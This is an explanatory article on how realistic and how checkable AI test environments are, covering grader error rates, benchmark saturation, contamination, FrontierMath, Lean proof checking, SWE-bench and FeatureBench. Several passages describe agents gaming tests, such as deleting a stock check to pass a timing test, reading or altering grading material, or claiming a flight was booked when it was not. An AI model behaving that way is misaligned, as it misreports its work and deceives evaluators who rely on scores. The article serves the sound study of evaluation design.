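# Realism of test environments for AI systems, from arithmetic questions to software engineering and simulated physics

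## What makes a test realistic, and what makes it checkable

A test environment for an AI system is everything the system can see and change during a test, including files, tools, networks, simulated people and sometimes a simulated physical world. Early tests of language models had almost no environment. Evaluators gave the model a question, and a program compared its answer with a key. Evaluators now also give models software projects to repair, failing computer systems to diagnose, simulated customers to serve and simulated robots to control. They added these tasks because leading models came to answer nearly all the older questions correctly, and because a right answer to a question is weak evidence that a model can do a job. The newer tests look more like work, but whether their scores deserve as much trust depends on how each score is produced.

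### The parts of a test

A *task* is a problem together with a rule for what counts as solving it, and a *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks. Many tasks now require an *agent*, an AI model that works in steps, using tools and receiving their results, whereas older systems gave a single answer. The *harness* is the software that connects the model to the test environment and runs the test. A *grader* scores the work, and may be an answer key, a program, a person or another AI model. It grades against the *ground truth*, which is the correct result, known independently of anything the tested system does.

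*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers by the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes between the transcript and the outcome. The transcript is the record of everything the agent wrote and did, while the outcome is the state of the environment when the agent stopped. An agent can write that it has booked a flight without having done so, which is why the grader should look for the reservation in the airline's database.

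### Realism and verifiability have separate dimensions

Realism is how closely a test matches the real work it represents in its tasks, information, tools, length, ambiguity and consequences. A test can be realistic in some of these respects and unrealistic in others. For example, a programming task may come from a real project and allow real tools, but include a clearer description of the fault than most customers would give, and the agent's mistakes may have no real consequences.

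Realism also differs from *construct validity*, which is how well a score measures the ability the test's authors say it measures. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that multiple-choice questions have low construct validity because people rarely ask models questions in that form. But a very lifelike test can have low construct validity too, for instance if the agent can look up the solution online.

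Verifiability is how cheaply, objectively and repeatably someone can check whether the work succeeded. Anthropic compares three kinds of grader on roughly these dimensions. Programs are fast, cheap, objective and repeatable, but they fail valid work that departs from the pattern their author expected. AI models can grade free-form work, but they cost more than programs, their verdicts vary from run to run, and people have to calibrate them. Human experts give the best judgments, but they are slow and expensive. To check the task itself, Anthropic proposes that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict.

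A grading program can still give the wrong verdict, and it can repeat the same mistake every time it runs. In one simulated airline task, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the grader failed it. Failing good work is called a *false reject*, and passing bad work is called a *false accept*.

### Five levels, and what pushes evaluators along them

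Kapoor and colleagues arrange tests along a gradient with roughly five levels. The first is question-and-answer benchmarks, and the second is open-ended chat. The third is agent benchmarks that record only whether the agent completed the task. At the fourth, evaluators also read the agent's logs to see how it succeeded or failed, but the environment is still closed and the tasks predefined. The fifth is *open-world evaluation*, in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks in a real setting and people judge it largely by studying what it did. In one such experiment, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an app in Apple's App Store.

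Tests have moved along this gradient mostly because of *saturation*, the point at which leading systems score so high that a test no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models on a benchmark by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks, but the exact count depends on their default setting, which treats a benchmark of 1,000 items as if it had about 32 and so makes ties more likely. When they altered that setting, most benchmarks changed category, although the ranking changed little.

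Tests saturate so quickly partly because of their form. Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators must specify a task precisely and make success automatically verifiable to turn it into a benchmark, and that developers can train a model against any task with those two properties. Evaluators therefore choose tasks that are harder to specify, but this is not always the right response. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news when the test was valid, because it means models have mastered the ability. They also found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with closed answers and those with open-ended ones, so loosening the answer format does not by itself delay saturation.

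The scoring method can hide differences between models. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored existing runs on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. The contest scores separated the ten best models into three groups. When the researchers replaced those scores with a pass or fail against the median human contestant, all ten tied. But graded scoring needs a quantity to measure, and they found one in only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work.

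### One slow checkout at every level

Suppose the checkout of an online shop has become slow. For a first-level test, an evaluator turns this into a word problem. Checkout calls the stock service, which takes 120 milliseconds. It then calls the payment and delivery services at the same time, and they take 340 and 90 milliseconds. How long does the customer wait? The answer is 120 + 340 = 460 milliseconds, because the delivery call finishes while the payment call is still running. Arithmetic provides the ground truth, and the grader compares two numbers. But the problem includes the three numbers that matter, and finding them is most of an engineer's work.

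The evaluator could instead ask for a function that takes service calls and their dependencies and returns the waiting time. The format is close to the second level, a single free-form answer, though code has the advantage over chat that a machine can run it. The task is more general because the function must handle any set of calls. No answer key can list all the correct programs, so the grader runs the function on a sample of inputs with known outputs. If no input in the sample contains a call that waits for two others, a function that mishandles that case will pass.

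At the third level, the agent receives the shop's several thousand files of code and a complaint that checkout is slow when a basket holds more than twenty items. It has to find the loop that queries the database once per item and rewrite it without breaking anything else. The task now involves searching, working with existing code and interpreting a vague request. *Hidden tests*, programs that the agent cannot see, check whether the repaired code behaves as required. If they expect one particular repair, they will fail an agent that found another. Timing the checkout alone is not enough, because an agent could pass by deleting the stock check. The agent can also alter files, possibly including some that the grader relies on. Kapoor and colleagues note that project maintainers would reject many of the repairs that pass the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports.

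When a live system fails, the agent doesn't even know that the code is at fault. Suppose checkout times climb from half a second to nine seconds, and the agent has logs, measurements and a command line. The cause is a changed setting that reduced the number of database connections the payment service may hold. In a closed environment, the evaluator can change that setting on purpose and so knows the cause exactly. The hard part is matching the agent's explanation to that cause. "The database is overloaded" describes a symptom. Restarting the payment service might clear the queue for ten minutes, and a grader that checks only response times would pass that fix, so fourth-level evaluators read the logs.

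At the fifth level, the shop is real and nobody planted the fault. The best available ground truth is what the shop's engineers concluded afterwards, and they may be wrong. Nobody can recreate the same conditions for a second agent, so agents can't be compared fairly either.

### Why more realism calls for deeper checks

The checkout gets harder to grade partly because the agent can access more things. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) generalize this argument in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, where they divide a test into four parts: environment, information flow, scoring and verification. Scoring assigns credit, and verification supplies evidence that the agent earned it through the ability under test. In the repair task, the hidden tests do the scoring, while verification would include checking that the agent did not read those tests or copy the shop's later fix from a public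 archive.

Shao and colleagues argue that a high score supports a claim about an ability only if success requires that ability. Any available action that can raise the score is in effect part of the task, whether or not the designers intended it. A more realistic test gives the agent more to see and influence, so each addition may let the agent score well without using the ability. The checks therefore have to grow along with the environment. Shao and colleagues apply this argument to five styles of test, which coexist and do not form a strict sequence in time.

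| Style of test | What the designers add | Main new risk | Matching check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Repeatable comparison | The model has memorised the answers | Search for leaked items; replace them |
| Emulated setting | Scripted interaction, open-ended behaviour | The agent steers the simulator or the judge | Try to fool the judge; compare simulators |
| Sandbox | Tools and observable feedback | The agent infers the rules that generate the tasks | Vary the hidden rules |
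| Container | Whole code repositories and system state | The agent finds grading material | Keep that material out of reach |
| Live test | Changing tasks, repeated feedback | Feedback gives away the target | Delay or isolate the feedback |

This shows that more shortcuts are possible, but it gives little evidence of how often agents take them. The same team audited agent runs and found supported problems in two thirds of the runs it examined from one benchmark and in none of those from five others.

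### How grading errors distort a score

Some damage occurs without any shortcut, simply because graders err, and its size follows from a short formula. Let *p* be the true success rate, the share of attempts that are really correct. Let *r* be the false-reject rate, the share of correct attempts that the grader fails, and *a* the false-accept rate, the share of wrong attempts that it passes. The score *S* is the share of all attempts that pass. Correct attempts contribute *p*(1 − *r*) to it and wrong ones contribute (1 − *p*)*a*, so

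*S* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a model judge with *a* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1 as an illustration. With those rates the formula gives:

| True success rate *p* | Correct work passed | Wrong work passed | Score *S* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (weak system) | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.42 | +0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 (strong system) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
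| 1.00 (perfect system) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The weak system looks twice as good as it is, and more than half of its passes are wrong work. The strong system's score is too low. The error in the score, *S* − *p*, equals (1 − *p*)*a* − *pr*, so as *p* rises, false accepts contribute less to it and false rejects contribute more. The two cancel at *p* = *a*/(*a* + *r*), here 0.75. Even a perfect system cannot score above 1 − *r*. Good work that the grader rejected makes up about 3% of the weak system's recorded failures (0.02 out of 0.58) and 56% of the strong system's (0.09 out of 0.16). An engineer who studies the strong system's failures to improve it will therefore mostly be looking at the grader's mistakes.

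Evaluators who know both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate, *p* = (*S* − *a*)/(1 − *r* − *a*), a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. But evaluators seldom know these rates, and published audits tend to report something else. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench with checked tasks, Dong, Zhan and Hu report that stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median leading agent's passing repairs. For an agent that scores 75%, and assuming no false rejects, that share of passes corresponds to a false-accept rate *a* of about 35%. The rejected share also differed between agents by more than chance, so applying the same correction to every agent would be misleading.

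In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong, because the grader had rejected valid work (10.7% of the runs) or the task was broken (4.7%). These are shares of failures, which again differ from *r*, and the team did not examine any passes.

### Is there a trade-off?

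The thesis that realism and verifiability trade off has considerable support. A grader needs success to be defined in advance, and much real work starts without such a definition. Shao and colleagues argue that richer environments need more checks. Realistic environments also take a lot of labour to build. *Anchor* (2026) cites TheAgentCompany, a simulated firm whose 175 tasks took roughly 3,000 person-hours to build, or about 17 hours each. Realism also makes tests harder to repeat. *WildClawBench* (2026) contrasts two related benchmarks, one that puts agents in fully native software and is not reproducible, and one that replaces the real services with scripted imitations.

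Still, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) rates benchmarks separately on the two qualities, with one mark for lifelike applications and another for programs that inspect the final state. The audit of failed computer-use runs also suggests that how the result is graded matters alongside how lifelike the setting is. It found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures in WorkArena, whose tasks involve records in the business software ServiceNow, but 5 among 23 in WebArena, which tests agents on websites and grades them partly by matching the text of their answers. These samples are too small to rank the two benchmarks.

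Design can also reduce the conflict. *TRACE* (2026) addresses a problem in diagnosis tasks, where a faint trace of the fault may be impossible to recover and a strong one turns diagnosis into pattern matching. It proposes separating the generation of cases from their acceptance. A simulator produces varied failures with noise and misleading signals. A second program, which is given the true cause but otherwise reads only the data the agent will see, then accepts a case only if the fault is detectable, stands out from the strongest misleading signal and can be told apart from rival causes. In the checkout example, the second program would keep an incident in which the connection limit shows up in the logs and discard one in which a burst of shoppers hides it completely.

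Real shops do have incidents of the kind the method discards, so its certainty comes from leaving out some of the hardest cases. It also leaves out decisions that involve no planted cause, such as whether to switch off product recommendations so that payments go through. The trade-off seems stricter for jobs with a larger share of such cases and decisions, and that share probably differs between repairing code and running the shop.

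## Questions with one checkable answer: arithmetic and mathematics

Mathematical answers are unusually easy to check, so evaluators have been able to make mathematics tests much harder while keeping the grading almost mechanical. School arithmetic was an early standard. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by researchers at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The mathematics was simple, but even the largest models of the time did poorly because they could not reliably carry out several steps in a row.

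### From word problem to score

A problem in this style might describe a baker who fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells three quarters of the rolls at 50 cents apiece, then ask how much money she takes in. The model writes out its working: there are 12 × 8 = 96 rolls, she sells 72 of them, and 72 × 0.50 = 36. A program then finds the final number in the reply, 36, and compares only that number with the answer key.

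Even this simple grader can make mistakes. If it takes the last number in the reply, a model that gives the correct answer and then adds "or 252 dollars a week" will fail, so evaluators usually ask for the answer in a fixed form. The grader will also pass a model whose two mistakes happen to cancel out, because it ignores the written working. Cobbe and colleagues used the working to improve the answers, not to grade them. They trained a second model, a "verifier", to judge solutions, had the first model write many of them, and submitted the one the verifier ranked highest. This raised scores significantly, but the verifier was part of the system being tested, and the submitted answers were still scored against the key.

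Questions with one checkable answer leave out most of what mathematicians do. Whoever writes a word problem already knows that it has an answer, but a mathematician has to choose a question, often without knowing whether the conjecture is true, and then write an argument that other specialists accept. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contrasts short-answer mathematics with research problems that need a complete argument, and says that the correctness of such arguments is hard to establish without expert review.

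### Wrong keys, leaked questions and changed numbers

Repeatable grading does not help when the answer key is wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to minimise wrong answers and ambiguous questions. They found that errors in the keys had hidden real model failures. If 4% of a key is wrong, a model that scores 96% seems to have reached the test's practical ceiling, and developers may blame the key for its remaining errors. On the cleaned questions, the leading models of early 2025 still failed some elementary word problems.

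Contamination is harder to notice because the questions and the key can both be correct. If a model's training data included GSM8K, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a new set of problems designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. A model that had learned school arithmetic should have done equally well on both. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new set, and several families of models did worse on it at almost every size. The drop also tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own examples, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This measure of memorisation is therefore associated with only about a third of the variation in how the models ranked by drop in accuracy.

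Other researchers have tried to correct the scores by calculation. *DCR* (2025) estimates how contaminated a model is on a given benchmark, and its adjusted GSM8K figures match the raw accuracy multiplied by one minus the contamination rate. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 59.5% with an estimated contamination of 36.1%, so its adjusted accuracy was 38.0%. This adjustment is severe, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also seen.

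Changing the numbers in the questions has a much smaller effect on a model of the same name and size. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) applied several levels of numerical change to GSM8K questions and counted logical errors separately from calculation errors. At the first level, Qwen 2.5 7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o made only about 1 percentage point more logical errors than on the original questions. The gap was 6 points for Gemma 2 2B and 4 for Mistral 7B, while Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini did 2 points better on the changed questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) reported a similar sign of contamination in some models.

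Both results can be right. A model that has memorised the method for a leaked problem, and not just its answer, will still solve it with new numbers. In that case, it is unclear whether the model's score overstates its ability. Calculation errors also rose steadily as the numbers in the changed questions grew, a weakness that has little to do with leaks.

All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and GSM8K no longer separates the leading systems. In the Sequoia Capital interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's Noam Brown recalls that developers still used GSM8K as the standard test in 2024. They then moved to MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and to the American contests AIME and USAMO. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can grade them, while USAMO requires written proofs.

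### Answers that nobody can guess

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, also uses questions with a single checkable answer, but they are far harder. Expert mathematicians wrote several hundred original problems, and all but twelve remain private to limit contamination. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest, which Epoch AI puts in a separate group called Tier 4, take days.

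An author can make an answer hard to guess and easy to check by asking for a specific value instead of a proof. For example, grading a proof of the formula for the number of ways to cover a chessboard with dominoes takes a mathematician. But an author can ask for the number of ways to cover the standard 8 × 8 board, which is 12,988,816. A solver is very unlikely to guess that number, and a program can compare it with the key at once. This textbook example is much easier than FrontierMath, but it also shows that a solver could get the right answer by programming a computer to count, without finding the formula or proving anything.

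In FrontierMath, the model can reason at length and run its own code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it must then submit a short Python function that returns the answer within 30 seconds. The answer is often a whole number or an algebraic expression. The grader gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one.

The answer keys were much less reliable than the comparison. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In June, it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Of these changes, 19 were among the 50 problems in Tier 4. If all 19 errors had made the stored answer wrong, a system that solved every Tier 4 problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the old version. Some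 of the errors may have been less damaging, but the harder questions clearly did not have better keys. Few people can check the answer to a problem that takes a specialist days to solve.

OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had expanded its evaluations on research problems after its models saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. This gives outsiders some reason to be cautious about an OpenAI model's score on it, although the access does not show that the model was trained on the problems.

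### What a proof checker guarantees

A numerical answer does not show whether the solver had a valid argument. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a grader check the argument itself. The author writes every definition, statement and step as code, and a small central program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The author has to mark any gap with the word "sorry", and a grader can reject any proof that depends on one. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in Lean.

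But the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, a type with no negative values. A careless translation can therefore turn a false claim about ordinary subtraction into a true formal statement. Research problems can be ambiguous in subtler ways. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a problem about the density of a set of numbers, where "density" has several technical meanings. An AI system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third.

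A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to turn a false argument for a true statement into Lean. The statement was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The argument wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0. The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted its proof. The proof was valid, but checking it did not show whether the written argument was correct.

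Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and published a paper with Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

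Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is in general harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no program can do for every case. Their result concerns all possible texts, so specialists can still compare a particular paper with its code. If a test has the model submit only Lean, the written proof doesn't matter, and evaluators mainly have to get the formal statement right.

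When a proof has not been formalised, readers have to find any errors themselves. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal reported that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain mistakes.

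OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explained that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean is good at catching sign errors, but only in steps that someone has formalised. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worried about the proofs without Lean verification, which were the majority. The three withdrawals can't be used to estimate an error rate, because independent mathematicians have yet to check much of the collection.

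### Unsolved problems as test items

A test made of unsolved problems has no answer key to leak, but evaluators first have to make sure that the problems are unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The model had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

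Without an answer key, evaluators also need another way to grade. They can choose problems whose solution would be an object that is hard to find but easy to test, such as a graph with certain properties, and write a checking program for each. Epoch AI does this in a benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems, but most open problems call for a general proof and don't fit the format. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because the checking programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. According to *About FrontierMath* (2026), even after a program accepts a solution, Epoch AI adds it to the headline chart only once a mathematician has confirmed it.

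Experts can grade written proofs directly, but this takes a lot of work. The First Proof project used ten problems that its contributors had solved without publishing the solutions. In its second round, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. They could judge novelty and exposition as well as correctness, but the organisers would have to repeat the process for every new system.

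Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom chose Lean for FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026. Bloom selected important problems that were still open in August, and these became 68 formal statements. A model has $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each one, without internet access. A separate program accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the given statement without extra assumptions. Because a model may disprove a statement, false conjectures can also be used as test items.

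Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. Two successes are too few to rank the models with much confidence, because if two equally able models solved two problems between them, both solutions would come from the same model about half the time. Repeated attempts are more informative. Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. With larger budgets and varied set-ups, it solved three more, but each of those solutions cost more than $300, so the score depends partly on how much Epoch AI allowed the model to spend. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

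The score also depends on two abilities, finding a proof and then formalising it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture with an 18-page written proof. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a derivation of a deep result that Lean's library lacked. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that requiring formal proofs may cause their scores to substantially understate mathematical ability.

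The number of unsolved problems also shrinks. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Those solutions may appear in later models' training data. Epoch AI can drop the affected problems and compare models on the rest, but the remaining test would be smaller and would probably contain a larger share of the hardest problems.

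The questions went from school arithmetic in GSM8K to research-level mathematics in Tier 4, but a model still received a complete question and returned one answer. Tier 4 was much harder, but not much more like a mathematician's job. The Erdős problems are more realistic in one respect, since mathematicians want the solutions for their own sake, although Bloom still chose the questions and the model received them as exact statements. A Lean check also does not measure whether anyone can learn from the proof. After the October release, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

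## Hidden tests for code: fixing bugs and implementing features

Evaluators can check a mathematical answer against a key, but they grade code by running it because many different programs can do the same job correctly. SWE-bench made hidden tests the usual way to grade code from agents that work on real software projects.

### From a merged fix to a score

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers develop software in public. Users report bugs there as *issues*. A developer with a fix submits it as a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) reports 2,294 tasks from twelve popular Python projects.

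One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. To resolve the issue, the agent must change how Django starts the command-line program of PostgreSQL, a database, so that Django passes the password through an environment variable, a named setting that one program hands to another. To build such a task, the evaluators find a merged pull request that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They separate the *reference fix* from the tests and restore the project's code to its state before the merge. The agent receives this older code and the text of the issue, but not the fix or the new tests. It searches the files, edits them and submits a *patch*, a list of lines to add and remove.

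The harness then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, described in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025). The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference fix is in place, so they check the repair. The *pass-to-pass* tests pass before and after the fix, so they catch a patch that breaks something else. In the Django task, a test supplies the password "secret" and checks that it arrives in the environment variable. The agent resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes, and its score is the share of tasks it resolves.

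### How much of a developer's work remains

The code, tools and bug report are real, and the agent has to find the fault without anyone narrowing down the files for it. But someone has already decided the bug is worth fixing. The agent can't ask the user what a vague sentence means, no reviewer sends the patch back, and no customer suffers if the patch is wrong.

The selection also favours tidy work, because it admits only changes that came with tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an even tidier subset of 500 tasks. Three professional developers judged each of the original tasks screened, and those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests were removed. This made the scores more trustworthy but the work less typical, since real requests are often unclear. The screeners thought that an engineer who knew the project could finish 39% of the remaining tasks within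 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. These time estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain cite a small trial by the research organisation METR in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of the "15-minute" tasks.

About 87% of the 500 tasks are bug fixes, and nearly half come from Django. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can make small, well-described repairs in well-known Python projects. It is weaker evidence of how well the agent would work on a company's private code, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

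The score also depends on the harness. DeepSeek's model R1-0528 resolved 33% of the tasks with Brand and Denain's harness, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different one. Companies compete over such figures, and by September 2025 they had submitted 74 of the 133 entries on the Verified leaderboard, according to Martinez and Franch.

### When the task is a feature

Collecting features in the same way is difficult because developers often spread one feature over several pull requests. For *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead took finished Python projects and cut working features out of them.

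Their program starts from a file of tests for one feature and adds several files of tests for other parts of the project. It runs them all and records which function calls which. A language model identifies the functions that the feature's tests are meant to check, and the program follows the calls from those functions, removing only functions that the other tests never use. It then checks that the reduced project fails the feature's tests and still passes the others, and that all the tests pass once the code is restored. People only had to write the installation commands, which took less than an hour for all 24 projects.

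The first version has 200 tasks. The agent extends the reduced project in most of them and builds the feature from scratch in the rest. The averages below are for the tasks that extend a project.

| Average per task | SWE-bench | FeatureBench |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the request | 195 | 4,818 |
| Lines in the reference solution | 33 | 790 |
| Files changed | 1.7 | 15.7 |
| Functions changed | 3 | 29 |
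| Fail-to-pass tests | 9 | 63 |
| All tests | 121 | 302 |

Part of this difference comes from selection, because Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks with more than 100 missing lines. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) also reports that comments and built-in documentation, which never run, make up 33.8% of FeatureBench's reference lines. Without them, about 520 lines would remain, still far more than in a typical SWE-bench fix.

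Agents did much worse on FeatureBench than on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified but only 11.0% of FeatureBench in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. Unfamiliar projects do not explain the drop. On the FeatureBench tasks from projects that SWE-bench also uses, Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 5.2% with another harness, OpenHands, and three other models resolved none.

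Zhou and colleagues also report partial credit, measured as the average share of a task's fail-to-pass tests that the agent's code passes. In *CodeSpec*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later ran the same 200 tasks with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. CodeSpec is their method for turning the agent's plan into checks that the agent can run while it works.

| Model | Harness | Tasks resolved | Fail-to-pass tests passed |
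|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | Codex | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 11.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenHands | 10.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | OpenHands | 5.5% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenHands | 9.0% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | 11.5% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | CodeSpec | 14.0% | 49.9% |

The two measures differ so much because a task counts as resolved only when every test passes. An agent that passes 60 of 63 tests gets 95% partial credit but does not resolve the task. The three failed tests could concern a rare input or the central purpose of the feature, and the percentage does not show which. The measures can also rank agents differently. Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenHands passed the largest share of tests among the 2025 models, yet it resolved fewer tasks than GPT-5.1-Codex.

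With the same OpenHands harness, the newer DeepSeek model resolved 18 tasks, compared with 11 for its predecessor. This improvement was slower than on SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026, so the low scores do not show what the leading systems can do now.

FeatureBench is not fully realistic, because the agent restores code that once existed and the rest of the project was written to fit it. That code had also been public, so a model could have seen it in training. Zhou and colleagues found that success hardly varied with the age of the code, which gives no sign that memory helped much. They can also generate new tasks from recent code when older ones leak.

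### Why a checkable request is longer than a real one

Suppose the owner of an online shop writes, "Customers should be able to pay with gift vouchers." For a developer, this is enough to start a conversation. An evaluator has to turn it into a task with a hidden test, which might look like this:

```python
from shop.payments import apply_voucher

def test_voucher_larger_than_total():
    assert apply_voucher(total=3000, voucher=5000) == (0, 2000)
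```

The test applies a 5,000-pence voucher to a 3,000-pence basket and checks that the function returns two numbers, 0 pence left to pay and 2,000 pence left on the voucher. An agent could build a voucher system that works in the shop but fails this test because it named the function `redeem_voucher`, put it in another file, counted in pounds or returned the two numbers in the opposite order. It could also fail because it made customers lose the remainder, as some shops do.

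To make the test fair, the evaluator must state the file, the name, the inputs, their units, the form of the result and the rule about the remainder, which turns the owner's nine words into a page. Each addition removes a possible false reject, but also a decision that a developer would have made or discussed with the owner. The main drawback of hidden tests is that evaluators have to complete part of the design before the test begins, because the tests can only call code whose name and behaviour the agent knows.

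Bug fixes mostly avoid the problem, because the broken function already has a name and other code depends on its inputs and outputs. FeatureBench has to supply this information, so its program takes the names, inputs and outputs from the removed code, and the descriptions from the documentation inside it. If there is no documentation, a language model writes the description from the code. Requests in both benchmarks average about six words per line of reference solution, but a bug report may describe only symptoms, whereas a FeatureBench request tells the agent what to build and how other code will call it.

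Zhou and colleagues removed the names and call formats from a random sample of 30 tasks to measure how much this information matters. GPT-5.1-Codex went from six resolved tasks to five, and Gemini 3 Pro went from three to one. These numbers are small, and the drop may understate the problem for new features, because the code around a removed feature can still show how the missing functions were used.

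Showing the agents the tests had a much larger effect. GPT-5.1-Codex then resolved 19 of the 30 tasks and Gemini 18. The amount of missing code was the same, so it alone cannot explain the earlier failures. An agent that can see the tests learns exactly what behaviour is expected and can keep editing until they all pass. It can also write code that works only for the tested inputs, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

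Another benchmark, FeatBench, avoids the long specification by limiting which features it includes. Shayanfar and colleagues explain that it accepts only pull requests that modify existing functions without adding or deleting any, and that it gives the agent no implementation hints. Its tests can rely on names already in the project, so the request can stay closer to a user's wording, but it excludes every feature that needs a new function.

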